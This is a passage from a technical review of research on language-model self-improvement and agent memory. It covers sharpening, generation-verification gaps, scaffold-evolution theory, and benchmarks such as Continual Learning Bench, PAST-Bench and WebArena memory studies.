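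Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on the most likely of 50 responses to each prompt. Phi3.5-Mini's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose by 19% relative to the original model's greedy answers, but its accuracy on easier school problems rose by only 2%. They report the best checkpoint from each training run, which makes the gains look somewhat larger.

### Disputes about sharpening

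Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, dispute that sharpening explains most of what reinforcement learning does for language models. They changed only the reward between training runs, using either the original model's log-probability for the response or the correctness of the final answer. With the log-probability reward, the small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 63.5% on 500 maths problems, then fell to 19.6% by the end of training. With the correct-answer reward, it finished at 66.9%.

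The collapse happened because each extra word multiplies a response's probability by a number no greater than one, so short responses tend to be likelier, and the model learned to stop early. When Mittal and colleagues computed the reward over a fixed length, the final score was 60.0%. The log-probability reward kept rising during training while accuracy fell, so the optimisation was working but the target was bad. This is good evidence that rewarding a model's own log-probability is a poor substitute for rewarding correct answers, at least for maths and models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. It doesn't establish that the correct-answer reward gave the models new abilities, which needs a different kind of experiment.

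*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival explanation of learning without feedback. Its method looks for the set of answers to many questions that is jointly most probable, with each answer conditioned on the others. For example, a model's answers might include both that 91 is prime and that 7 times 13 is 91. Revising one answer at a time to fit the rest should remove the contradiction. The paper proves that this method favours the set of answers with the shortest description under the pretrained model, and that using the pretrained model in this way gives the best worst-case guarantee among comparable methods. The guarantee depends on how well pretraining approximated the truth, and a consistent set of false answers would also score well.

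*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) questions whether the data-processing inequality is the right starting point. Standard measures of information assume an observer with unlimited computing power, who could see every consequence of the rules of chess at once. Real learners can't, so working out consequences can teach them something. One example is AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at board games by playing against itself, without learning from human games. The paper defines "epiplexity" as the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data, and shows that computation alone can increase it.

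Huang and colleagues also describe self-improvement as a computational phenomenon, which narrows the disagreement. But the AlphaZero example still counts against reading their result as a general limit on learning without human data. AlphaZero did have an advantage over a language model that grades its own essays, because the rules of the game determine who won.

### The gap between generating and checking

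A model can judge its answers in other ways than by their probability, for example by rereading each one and marking it right or wrong. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much such checks are worth. Let J(f) be the average score of model f, and let f[w] be its output after filtering or reweighting by its own checks. The generation-verification gap is:

gap(f) = J(f[w]) − J(f)

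Suppose a model answers half its questions correctly, and its checks accept 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Two thirds of the accepted answers are then right, compared with half of all its answers, so the gap is about 17 points. If the checks accept 60% of both right and wrong answers, the gap is zero and the model has nothing to learn from the checks.

Self-training depends on whether a model's checks are more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. This result is often summarised as saying that self-training works only where a model checks better than it generates, which is a little loose. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time and its checks are right only 70% of the time, checking can still raise the accuracy of its accepted answers to about 95%.

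Song and colleagues give three conditions for improvement. The model's answers must vary in quality, its checks must be informative, and training must reproduce the filtered output faithfully. If training loses at most ε, the next model satisfies:

J(fₜ₊₁) − J(fₜ) ≥ gap(fₜ) − ε

The gap varied greatly between tasks. On factual questions it was below 1 point for models of every size, presumably because checking an answer takes the same knowledge as producing it. The largest Qwen-2 model solved 9% of small Sudoku puzzles unaided, and filtering added 17 points, but the smaller models gained nothing. On school maths problems, the gap fell almost to zero after two or three rounds. The chance of finding at least one right answer in many attempts also fell, probably because the models filtered out rare correct answers.

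After the first round, two models scored higher than their gap predicted because fine-tuning had taught them the required answer format, so some of the apparent gain did not come from better reasoning.

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, extend this work with equations for the whole course of training. They assume that the gap G between unfiltered and filtered answers drives improvement in both, and that the unfiltered answers improve faster. The gap then decays exponentially towards a limit:

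G(t) ≈ G∞ + δe^(−ct)

Here t is training time, G∞ is the gap that remains at the end, δ is the part that training closes and c is the speed. If each round halves the part still to close, an eighth of it is left after three rounds, which fits the early plateaus that Song and colleagues saw. Sun and colleagues fit the equations to data rather than deriving them from how networks learn. They also measure ability by how uncertain the model is about its responses, so a model that becomes confidently wrong would seem to improve. The result was better when they let a different model do some of the checking, and the timing of this outside help during training made little difference.

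### Limits on agents that rewrite their own scaffold

Many personal assistants run on a model their users can't retrain, so only the scaffold can change. Gan, Gong and Liu (2026), in *Harness Evolution as Learning*, study this case, using "harness" for the scaffold. They split the shortfall between the scaffold an agent ends up with and the user's ideal into three parts:

shortfall = approximation error + generalisation error + optimisation error

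Approximation error is the error that remains even with the best permitted scaffold. Generalisation error comes from limited evidence about the user. Optimisation error occurs when the update procedure fails to find the best scaffold the evidence supports.

Their first theorem compares scaffolds that only add text, such as notes, with scaffolds that can also run code or alter the agent's actions. They treat the frozen model as a mixture of behaviours from its training and assume that notes can change the proportions but not the behaviours. If no such mixture comes close enough to what the user wants, better notes can't remove the error, but code might. The assumption is strong because it also requires the proportions to depend only on the notes, not on the task.

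To test this, they had Claude Haiku 4.5 carry out simulated everyday tasks, such as sending messages and payments, for users with set preferences. Stating the preference in text was enough for simple ones. For example, violations of "end messages with my first name" fell from 100% to zero. Preferences that needed calculation or inference from past behaviour were harder:

| Preference | Violations with the rule stated in text | With a checker that rejects mistakes | With code that supplies or applies the answer |
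|---|---|---|---|
| Add a checksum based on message length | 50% | 38% | 17% |
| Pay with the user's usual card | 78% | 39% | 0% |
| Include a running total of payments | 44% | 0% | 0% |

The results support using code for arithmetic, but they are weak evidence for the theorem. Gan and colleagues classified a preference as unachievable through text because the model kept violating it after a clear description, so the contrast between text and code was partly a result of how they classified preferences. They also stopped the model from running its own code and wrote the successful code themselves.

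The second theorem concerns the length of the notes. Suppose a user has d yes-or-no preferences, the agent stores L notes, and it divides n pieces of feedback equally between them. Each piece is correct with probability ½ + γ, and the agent takes a majority vote for each note. Its expected shortfall is then at most:

(d − L)₊/d + L · exp(−2γ²⌊n/L⌋)

The first term is the share of preferences with no note, which falls to zero once L reaches d. The second term limits the error from wrong notes, and it grows with L because each note has less evidence behind it. With 8 preferences and 240 pieces of feedback that are right 80% of the time, the bound is 0.50 for 4 notes, 0.04 for 8 and 0.13 for 10. For 20 notes it exceeds 1, so it no longer limits the error. Because this is only an upper bound, having more notes may increase the error, but the bound doesn't prove that it will.

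In the matching experiment, violations fell from about 77% with no notes to 20% with 10 notes, then rose to between 25% and 27% with 20 to 150 notes. The curve has the predicted shape, but a shortage of feedback may not have caused the rise. Gan and colleagues built the longer files by reusing statements from one fixed pool, so the length of the notes or conflicts between different wordings could explain it instead.

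Their third theorem covers agents that keep updating their notes. Imagine an updater that turns every "sign with my first name" into "sign with my full name and be polite". Even if someone gave it perfect notes, its next update would make them worse. Let β be the least distance by which an update keeps moving the best-supported notes, ρ < 1 a measure of how strongly updates pull different sets of notes together, and μ how steeply errors grow with distance from the best notes. In the long run, the optimisation error is at least:

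μβ² / (2(1 + ρ)²)

More interactions don't remove this error, but the theorem assumes that the updater has a persistent bias (β > 0), and whether real updaters have one is an empirical question. Gan and colleagues tested simplified versions of four published methods on five preferences over 24 interactions. The violation rate was 88% with no memory and 7% with all five preferences written out correctly. The two best methods, ACE and TEPA, ended near 48%, and Reflexion barely improved.

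Missing information could explain much of that remaining gap. For two of the five preferences, the simulated user complained that something was wrong with a payment note but never gave the required wording. If all five preferences applied equally often, failing only those two would produce a violation rate of 40%. But a cruder updater that rewrote its whole memory each time still had a violation rate near 78% even with complete corrections. Good feedback and a good way of storing it both seem necessary.

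### What outside feedback can add

The theorems on sharpening and the generation-verification gap describe a model that learns only from its own judgments. A failed test, a user's correction or a checked proof can provide information that those judgments would never have provided. Suppose a model writes the correct database query once in 1,000 attempts and gives one particular wrong query half the time. Sharpening would eliminate the correct query. A reliable test would identify it after about 1,000 attempts on average, and further training could then make it common.

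Outside feedback removes the limit set by a model's own judgment, but finding a good response still takes many attempts. Foster and colleagues prove, for a simple class of models, that a learner with an outside reward can manage with relatively few reward checks even when the original model rarely produces good responses. But the computing time still has a lower bound that depends on how rare those responses are, up to a limit set by how far training may move the model from its starting point.

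More detailed feedback can reduce the number of attempts an assistant needs. If a query requires four choices with ten options each, there are 10,000 combinations, and an assistant told only whether each attempt passed or failed might have to try nearly all of them. If the user points out which of the four choices are wrong, the assistant needs at most ten attempts. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) introduces a measure of how much each piece of written feedback reveals about the unknown reward. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) applies this measure to written critiques and finds that learning from them is no harder than learning from rewards if the critiques are informative about the reward.

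New information can still be useful to only one user, as the meaning of "vrf" is. The bandit and sharpening theorems assume that later contexts or prompts come from the same distribution as those the system learned from, and Gan and colleagues define error over a single user's tasks. Such a guarantee can therefore hold in full even if no other user benefits.

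## Experiments that switch stored experience on and off

An assistant's score can rise over a month because the questions got easier or because the vendor changed the model. Researchers can rule out both explanations by running the same system twice on the same tasks, letting it keep its notes, logs or conversation history between tasks in one run and wiping them before each task in the other. The model, tools and grader stay the same, so a consistent difference in score must come from the stored experience. In *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, Lorica (2026) recommends this comparison to companies that use agents, because an agent can solve 95% of its tasks without getting any better at them.

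Suppose a database assistant answers 60% of the questions correctly in the first half of a test and 75% in the second. Testers also run a copy but keep wiping its memory, and it scores 60% and then 72%. The copy can't have learned anything, so 12 points of the assistant's 15-point rise come from easier questions and the other 3 come from its memory.

### Six tasks with something to discover

Asawa and colleagues built Continual Learning Bench around this comparison. The benchmark, which is the source of the product-review database described earlier, has six tasks, each a sequence of related problems.

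| Task | Length | What the agent can discover | What earns points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring a radio band | 90 scans | Which channels exist, including silent ones | Overlap between the reported and true channels |
| Fixing software bugs | 19 issues | Where the main code is and how to test it | Solving an issue in few steps |
| Estimating patient survival | 20 datasets from 5 studies | Traits that predict survival in every study | Beating a simple average |
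| Querying a database | 40 questions | Table names, units and formats | Answering correctly with few queries |
| Playing poker | 120 hands | The opponent's fixed strategy | Profit |
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 years | Growth rates shared by groups of products | Small forecasting errors |

The problems within a task share a hidden structure, such as column names or an opponent's betting habits, which the agent can work out only from experience. In the radio task, for example, transmitters fall silent for long stretches. An agent that sees only the current scan will miss them, but a record of earlier scans lets it keep them on its map.

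Stringing together problems from an ordinary benchmark would not produce tasks like these. Benchmark designers usually want varied, independent problems, so solving one gives little help with the next. A stronger model could also score well without learning anything during the test, because the problems test abilities that a model can acquire in training.

Asawa and colleagues therefore set three conditions. Agents must start well below the maximum score, the problems must share a structure that general training wouldn't reveal, and early problems must give the agent information it can use later. Two authors reviewed each task, and then two or three experts in the field judged whether it was realistic and whether remembering the early problems would help with later ones.

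The bug-fixing task meets these conditions least well. Its issues come from an existing benchmark, SWE-bench, and concern two public code repositories that the models may have seen in training. One system earned 10 of the 19 available points without any memory, so it had less room to improve than on most of the other tasks.

### Calculating the gain

For problem t, the gain is the difference between two rewards:

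gₜ = rₜ(with history) − rₜ(without history)

A hard problem lowers both rewards, so its difficulty largely cancels out. Because the six tasks use different scales, Asawa and colleagues also express each system's average gain as a share of the improvement still available to it:

normalised gain = (r̄ with history − r̄ without history) / (r_max − r̄ without history)

Here r̄ is the average reward over the whole task and r_max is the highest average a system could reach.

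In the database task, the agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of those queries used, so an agent that needs 3 queries scores 0.8. A wrong answer scores 0. The programming assistant Claude Code, running on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 22.05 points over the 40 questions with its history and 8.20 without it. The maximum score is 40, so the largest possible gain was 31.80 points. The actual gain was 13.85, which gives a normalised gain of 13.85/31.80, or 43.6%.

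The 43.6% figure is a normalised gain in reward, not a rise in accuracy. The reward combines accuracy with speed, so the gain could come from more correct answers, fewer wasted queries, or both. Normalising gives a system that starts high more credit for the same gain. Going from 0.8 to 0.9 captures half of the available improvement, while going from 0.2 to 0.3 captures an eighth.

### Plain history compared with memory systems

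Asawa and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and memory design. In the simplest design, the model's context holds the whole history of the task, including earlier problems and their results. Another gives the model a notepad that it updates at every turn. A third, Mem0, automatically extracts facts from the history and fetches the ten most relevant at each step. A fourth, ACE, keeps a "playbook" of lessons and revises it after every problem.

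Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its plain history did best, with an average normalised gain of 25.4%. A full run cost about $30. ACE, running on GPT-5.4, gained 8.6% and was the most expensive system, at about $63. The averages hide large differences between tasks, which become clear when the gain on each task is divided by the improvement available:

| Normalised gain | Sonnet 4.6, plain history | Sonnet 4.6, notepad | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | ACE, GPT-5.4 |
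|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio band | 24% | 23% | 35% | 0% |
| Software bugs | 23% | 8% | 6% | 18% |
| Patient survival | 7% | 16% | −13% | 13% |
| Database | 25% | 11% | 44% | 7% |
| Poker | 3% | −25% | 7% | 0% |
| Furniture sales | 71% | 75% | 65% | 13% |
| Average | 25.4% | 18.2% | 23.9% | 8.6% |

Much of Sonnet's lead comes from the furniture forecasts. Without that task, its average with plain history would be about 16%.

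In poker, Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (the larger of the game's two compulsory bets) over 120 hands without memory, but only about 115 with the notepad. The opponent's strategy changes four times during the task, so notes about one strategy may have led to bad bets against the next.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history beats dedicated memory systems, but their results for GPT-5.4 only partly support this. Plain history gained 20.1%, well ahead of ACE and of the notepad, at 7.8%, but Mem0 gained 20.2% at almost the same cost. The margins of error are wide, and they would be wider if the team had run each memoryless baseline more than once. Plain history also benefits from the length of the test, since a sequence of 40 database questions fits in a model's context but a year of office work probably wouldn't.

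These models are no longer the strongest available. In late November 2026, the leaderboard that Asawa and colleagues maintain still listed the same 12 systems and had no results for newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Its averages also differ slightly from the paper's. On the leaderboard, Sonnet 4.6 with plain history and Claude Code both average 24.1%, and ACE averages 7.7%.

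### Retaining old knowledge and adapting to new

Two systems can have the same gain even though one might learn quickly but lose what it knows when conditions change, while the other learns slowly and keeps more. To separate these abilities, Asawa and colleagues divide each task into stretches with stable conditions, such as the questions before and after a change to the database. On the first problem of a new stretch, the agent has only older knowledge, so they count any gain there as stability. They count gains on the remaining problems as plasticity, because by then the agent has had feedback on the new conditions. The two parts add up to the normalised gain.

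Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad showed the most stability. Claude Code and the systems with plain history mostly showed more plasticity, and ACE had almost no stability.

The split between stability and plasticity is rough. If the database task has two stretches of 20 questions, only questions 1 and 21 count towards stability, and no agent has useful history at question 1. Even a perfect result at question 21 would contribute only about 3 points to Claude Code's 43.6%. Plasticity also includes some retention, because an agent that uses a fact from question 22 to answer question 40 must have retained it.

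Individual runs show more clearly how the agents failed. In the furniture task, one agent noticed that it had forecast too many sales of a king-size bed frame in New York, so it predicted flat sales for the next five years. Its score then fell slightly, from 0.945 to 0.936, and it switched to growth of about 16% a year. The agent should have learned the growth rate, one of the stable facts, from several years of data, but it reacted to the latest result each time.

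In the survival task, another agent had seen earlier studies that measured family history and cognitive test scores. When a later study left them out, the agent didn't use the information in its history. It decided that the 28 patient groups defined by these variables didn't apply and gave all 28 the same estimate.

### Wiping the context between sessions

Most people start new sessions with an assistant instead of keeping one long conversation open. *PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) therefore clears the context between tasks, so an agent can carry forward only what is in its memory, saved files or stored skills.

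Their benchmark has 26 scenarios, each made up of several sessions, or "episodes", with 204 episodes in total. In a typical scenario, the agent first attempts a task with no relevant experience. Then, in a learning episode, it encounters something worth keeping, such as a user's preference or a procedure for fixing a failed software release. A later episode requires that information without repeating it. The researchers run this later episode with the agent's stored material available and again with it blocked, using the same prompt, tools and grader.

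Control episodes check for other explanations for a gain. Some remove the earlier material, and others add similar but irrelevant information, outdated memories or the wrong skill. Xue and colleagues accept a gain as evidence of learning only if it is larger than these alternatives could explain.

They tested seven models with Hermes, an agent framework, which is a ready-made scaffold for running a model as an agent. Scores run from 0 to 1. Stored experience raised the overall score of every model, by between 0.13 for MiniMax-M2.7 and 0.24 for GPT-5.4. The benefit to GPT-5.4 varied greatly with the kind of material:

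| What the agent had to do | Without stored experience | With it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall a fact or preference | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.37 |
| Use a corrected fact instead of the old one | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| Repeat a multi-step procedure | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Look up material already in storage | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.07 |

The large gain on recalled facts is unsurprising, because an agent with no access to a user's preference can at best guess it. Procedures are more demanding because the agent has to save the steps in a usable form, find them again, and carry them out in order with the right tools. The last row measures whether the agent remembers to check its storage. The researchers put the material there before the scenario began, so this row doesn't really test learning from experience.

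### Two ways to gain 0.13

Xue and colleagues also compared frameworks running the same model, MiniMax-M2.7. Stored experience raised the overall scores of Hermes and another framework, nanobot, by 0.13 each. Hermes improved on all four kinds of task, most of all on recalled facts, where it gained 0.26. Nanobot gained 0.37 on corrected facts but only 0.06 on recalled ones, and its score on procedures fell by 0.06. Stored experience lowered the score of a third framework, Agent-Zero, by 0.08 overall and by 0.27 on recalled facts.

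The benchmark also scores whether a gain came about in the intended way. If an agent is supposed to save a preference and read it back later, its logs should contain both steps. An agent that writes a note, never opens it and then guesses correctly would score poorly. Nanobot scored lower than Hermes (0.57 against 0.64) because its logs had no consistent pattern of saving something and then reading it.

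This second score is useful for finding faults, but it can be unfair to an agent that stores things in an unexpected place. For example, an agent might save a company policy as a skill instead of a memory and still use it well. Xue and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that future tests delete or corrupt one stored item to see whether the agent's behaviour changes. Deleting items one at a time would extend the on/off comparison from the whole store to individual items.

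The researchers call the comparison "a strong design control rather than a causal proof". That seems a little too cautious if they repeat the runs and only the stored material differs. The comparison then gives good evidence that the stored material as a whole caused the gain, though it doesn't identify which note was responsible. A single pair of runs could still differ by chance.

### How a larger gain can mean a worse agent

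The gain from stored experience is the score with it minus the score without it, so the gain can grow even when both scores fall. Xue and colleagues added a rule to Hermes that blocks certain answers until the agent has checked its stored material. With MiniMax-M2.7, the gain rose from 0.13 to 0.17, although the score with stored experience fell from 0.66 to 0.55. The score without it fell further, from about 0.53 to 0.38, possibly because the rule sends the agent looking for memories that it can't reach.

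The same thing happened on a smaller scale with Hermes+, an improved framework that combines this rule with four other changes. Its gain was 0.15, compared with 0.13 for Hermes, but both frameworks scored 0.66 with stored experience, and the difference in gain was smaller than the variation between runs. Hermes+ handled corrected facts better than Hermes (0.74 against 0.62) but procedures much worse (0.38 against 0.55).

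Someone choosing an assistant should therefore look first at its score with memory on, since that is how they will use it. The gain over its score with memory off shows how much of that performance comes from stored experience.

### Anthropic's tests with newer models

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) starts from the problem that an agent must decide what is worth remembering before it knows what will come next. Anthropic counts only knowledge that lasts between sessions as memory. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese news article, explains that this excludes changes to the weights, learning within one conversation, and the summaries Claude writes when a conversation grows too long. By this definition, the plain history that did so well on Continual Learning Bench isn't memory.

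Some of Anthropic's tests ran that benchmark's database task on models missing from the public leaderboard. According to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved unchecked guesses after getting answers wrong. Opus 5, the first Claude model to complete the whole process, tested its rules before saving them and also stored past answers and warnings about traps in the data. The later Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 gained markedly from their memory.

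This suggests that the weak results for notepads in Continual Learning Bench are partly due to the models of the time. A model that saves untested guesses to a notepad will pass its mistakes on to later sessions. If newer models check their guesses more before saving them, the same notepad could be much more useful.

Anthropic also had several models play the video game *Pokémon Red*, where players progress by collecting badges. According to 杨, the older model Sonnet 3.7 recorded battles, items and characters indiscriminately and had 413 files after 10,000 steps. It spent more and more effort searching them and won one badge. Fable 5 kept nine files of plans and rules it had confirmed, and won four badges. Opus 5.5 finished the game.

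These results don't show how much the notes contributed, because Fable 5 is a far stronger model than Sonnet 3.7 and would probably play better even if neither could take notes. A tester would have to run each model with and without notes to measure their effect. Changing the instructions gave better evidence for selective notes. When Anthropic told models to record only their failures, memory helped less, so letting the model choose what to record worked better than that fixed rule.

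Anthropic calls it "dreaming" when Claude rereads its logs between sessions and revises its notes. In one *Pokémon* run, Claude had written down the wrong location for a building and kept walking in circles as a result. After comparing the note with the original log, it corrected the mistake and got past that part of the game. This is only one case, but it shows an advantage of keeping the raw record, since an agent that had kept only its summary would have had nothing to check it against.

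The process can also organise material into a wiki of linked pages. *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, describes a test with Opus 5 on 25 questions about company documents. With the wiki and a search tool, the answers met 61% of the grading criteria, compared with 53% for search alone. An 8-point difference on 25 questions could be noise. On another task, where finding a single document was usually enough to answer the question, the wiki brought no clear benefit but still took computing to build and maintain.

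### When memory is worse than none

A note that was correct when the agent wrote it can later become wrong. Continual Learning Bench tests for this by changing its database after question 20. One change adds a column with new electronics prices but leaves the old price column in place. An agent that relies on its old notes can still run its usual query, which returns a plausible but outdated price and no error message.

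Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, measured how much harm outdated notes can do. Their simulated agent had to choose the right way of using a tool for each kind of task, and partway through the experiment the right choices changed. They compared several memory designs over 50 runs. During the period when the old choices were wrong, the success rates were:

| Memory design | Success rate |
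|---|---|
| No memory | 0.309 |
| Append-only, which keeps every note in use | 0.210 |
| Last-write-wins, which replaces a note after a new success | 0.210 |
| TEPA, which withdraws notes that stop working | 0.950 |

The append-only agent did about a third worse than an agent with no memory. Zhou and colleagues found nearly the same pattern when the agent's actions ran on real files. The success rate was 0.203 with append-only memory and 0.298 without memory.

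They also derive a simple condition for when this will happen. Let ξ be the probability that the system fetches an outdated note, η the probability that the agent then follows it, and b the benefit of the notes that are still correct. Append-only memory is worse than no memory when:

ξη > b

Suppose a database assistant fetches an outdated note for half of its questions and follows it 80% of the time. This lowers its accuracy by 40 points. If its other notes add 25 points, it would do 15 points better with an empty memory. If it followed the outdated notes only 40% of the time, the loss would be 20 points and its memory would give a net gain of 5 points.

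Last-write-wins failed because it learned only from successes. While the agent followed the old note, it kept failing and had no new success to record. TEPA also counts failures. It groups notes by topic and stops using a note if, for example, fewer than about a third of its recent uses have succeeded. The old note stays in an archive, so the agent can bring it back if conditions change again.

Last-write-wins, a simpler method, did as well as TEPA on a separate benchmark that states each updated fact in the text. A database assistant can therefore overwrite its old note when an employee says that the company has renamed a table. But if nobody mentions the change and queries start to return odd results, the assistant needs some way to lower its confidence in the note.

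The figure of 0.210 is not an estimate for current assistants. Zhou and colleagues used a fixed program in place of a language model in these tests, to keep the model's randomness out of the results. A real model might notice that two notes disagree, or investigate after a few failures. They also gave every system clean labels for what each note was about, whereas a real assistant would have to recognise that "prices are in cents" and "electronics now use dollars" concern the same thing.

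The results for corrected facts in PAST-Bench, which did use real models, are more encouraging. All seven models scored 0.12 to 0.36 higher on these tasks with stored experience. But the logs contained the same kind of failure. Hermes often recorded a correction in one session, then in the next session read an older file that still had the original value.

Notes in memory can do harm because they are outdated or because they were wrong from the start. For example, the assistant may have saved an untested guess or a user's false belief as a fact.

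### Whether the gain would help anyone else

Switching memory on and off shows that the notes helped, but not whether they would help other users or workplaces. Asawa and colleagues deliberately built the tasks in Continual Learning Bench around structures that are not general capabilities, so it is a good test of learning on the job but especially unlikely to reveal general skill. Claude Code's 43.6% on the review database could therefore come entirely from facts about that database. This is more likely because Wang and colleagues found, in their work on stored queries, that most of the benefit came from such facts.

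Much of the gain in PAST-Bench is local too, because it comes from one user's preferences or one company's policies. Xue and colleagues describe what they measure as a foundation for recursive self-improvement, not as full recursive self-improvement. Of their four kinds of material, procedures are the most likely to be useful elsewhere, but the gains on procedures were modest, at 0.19 for GPT-5.4 and between 0.03 and 0.14 for the other six models. Even these procedures may depend on one company's tools.

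A small addition to the bug-fixing task could separate general skill from local knowledge. The agent works through nine issues in the code repository tablib and then ten in another, tenacity. Testers could freeze its notes after the ninth issue and give them to a fresh copy of the agent, which would start on tenacity. A second fresh copy would work on the same issues without notes. File locations and test commands from tablib would be of little use in tenacity, so if the copy with notes did consistently better, the advantage would probably come from debugging methods that work in both repositories.

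## Experiments that repeat, reorder and replace the tasks

An on/off comparison measures how much stored experience helped one agent on one sequence of tasks. The result might change if the run were repeated or the tasks reordered, and the stored experience might not help with tasks the agent hadn't met. When researchers made these changes, several promising gains shrank or disappeared.

### Two ways to write notes

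*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) retested two methods that let web-browsing agents learn from past tasks. In one, Agent Workflow Memory, a model writes a short procedure, called a workflow, after each success. One workflow finds a code project's top contributors by opening the project's page, clicking "Commits" and then clicking "Contributors". Each workflow has two to five steps and leaves out the answer so the agent can reuse it for other projects. The software discards duplicates and puts every remaining workflow into the agent's context for each later task.

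ReasoningBank learns from failures too. After each task, a model writes up to three notes, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of advice. For each new task, the software fetches only the notes that seem most relevant.

Earlier tests of such methods typically ran the tasks once, in the benchmark's own order. Ye and colleagues at Salesforce used three benchmarks. WebArena has 812 tasks on shopping, mapping, discussion and code-hosting sites, VisualWebArena has 910 tasks that involve images, and SCUBA has 267 usable tasks in customer-management software. The team ran each method three times on every benchmark. On WebArena and VisualWebArena, they also ran each method three times in each of two shuffled orders.

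GPT-5-mini carried out the tasks and wrote the notes. Both methods got better feedback in the retest than they usually do, because the notes were based on the benchmark's own record of whether the agent had succeeded, whereas the original methods relied on another model's judgment.

### Repeating the run

Even agents without memory gave different results from run to run. On WebArena's 180 GitLab tasks, the best and worst of three memoryless runs were 4.4 points apart, compared with 7.8 points for runs with ReasoningBank. Ye and colleagues compared the standard deviation between runs with and without each of the two methods on 12 groups of tasks. It was higher with the method in 17 of the 24 cases, lower in five and the same in two.

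Memory could amplify luck, because an early success or failure changes the notes, which then affect later tasks. But 17 out of 24 is weaker evidence for this than it appears. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, and each memoryless estimate serves as the baseline for both methods. In one group of SCUBA tasks, the memoryless runs were almost identical, perhaps by chance, so both methods appeared to multiply the spread at least fivefold. When Ye and colleagues tried ReasoningBank with two other models, the spread rose in 7 of 12 cases for one and 5 of 12 for the other, about what chance would produce. Large differences between runs are well established, even if memory doesn't always add to them.

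In the default order, ReasoningBank raised the success rate on WebArena from 54.8% to 56.3%. This 1.5-point gain had a p-value of 0.23, meaning that if memory made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in about 23% of such experiments. Three more runs of each agent brought the averages to 54.2% without ReasoningBank and 55.6% with it, and the p-value to 0.07, so a small gain is plausible but unproven. With ReasoningBank, success rose from 45.8% to 52.8% on the shopping tasks but fell from 53.2% to 48.6% on the map tasks.

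These gains are small compared with the effect of a better agent. In an earlier test, Agent Workflow Memory raised the WebArena score of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 32.7% to 36.3%. The agent that Ye and colleagues used scored 54.8% without memory. It had both a newer model and a different scaffold, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the model, but the two upgrades together raised the score far more than memory did.

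ReasoningBank allows a closer comparison because both tests used Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its developers reported a rise from 46.7% to 53.9%, while Ye and colleagues got a rise from 49.0% to 51.0%. The scaffolds and task sets still differed, but the result suggests that a different model isn't the only reason the gain shrank.

### Shuffling the tasks

Changing the order did more damage than repeating the run. The table gives average success rates:

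| Task order | WebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | WebArena, ReasoningBank | VisualWebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 54.8% | 54.8% | 54.9% | 54.9% |
| Default order | 54.1% | 56.3% | 54.5% | 55.6% |
| First shuffle | 49.1% | 49.8% | 52.4% | 56.0% |
| Second shuffle | 49.8% | 50.7% | 52.9% | 56.4% |

On WebArena, ReasoningBank's 1.5-point gain became an average loss of 4.5 points, and an agent that started every task with an empty memory would have done better.

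WebArena's tasks seem to get harder in numbered order, perhaps because the benchmark's builders started with easy ones. In two of the three task sequences that Ye and colleagues plotted, the memoryless agent succeeded on about 75% of the early tasks and on fewer than 40% after task 150. An agent that starts with easy tasks succeeds often, so it fills its notes with methods that work. If it started with hard tasks, it would have fewer successes to learn from, and its explanations of its failures might be wrong.

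Nobody tested this explanation directly, for example by running the tasks from hardest to easiest. Shuffling may also separate similar tasks that used to follow one another. The comparison uses the same memoryless score for every order, which is fair only if tasks make no lasting changes to the test websites. Some WebArena tasks post messages or change settings, so without a reset between tasks, the order could affect the score of even an agent with no memory.

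The loss also didn't occur on VisualWebArena, where ReasoningBank did slightly better in the shuffled orders than in the default one. In one shuffled order on WebArena, GPT-OSS-120B scored 40.6% without memory and 37.0% with ReasoningBank, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 49.0% to 48.0%. Task order can clearly reverse a gain, but 4.5 points is not a typical figure for agents in general.

Most assistants don't receive tasks in a planned order. Employees who use a database assistant, for example, ask questions as they come up, and the hardest one may come on the first morning. Testers can check for order effects quite cheaply, since running all 812 WebArena tasks without memory cost Ye and colleagues about $25.

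### Wrong lessons in the notes

Ye and colleagues read a sample of ReasoningBank's notes to find out what had gone wrong. Many recommended using an API, a way for programs to request data directly, because the model writing the notes had no information that the agent could only operate a browser. Other notes advised asking the user for confirmation, but the test had no user to answer, so the agent could be left waiting until time ran out.

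Some wrong lessons came from ambiguous tasks. In one, a user with jaw bruxism (teeth grinding) asked the agent to "show me something" that could help. The benchmark required a page on the shopping site with a mouth guard, but the agent gave medical advice and failed. The agent then wrote a note to gather details about the patient before giving such advice, which would be sensible for a doctor but doesn't help with shopping tasks.

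The benchmark was sometimes wrong. When an agent correctly reported spending of "$0.00", the grader rejected the answer because it didn't match the expected "0". The agent then stored a suggestion to check whether the user had other accounts.

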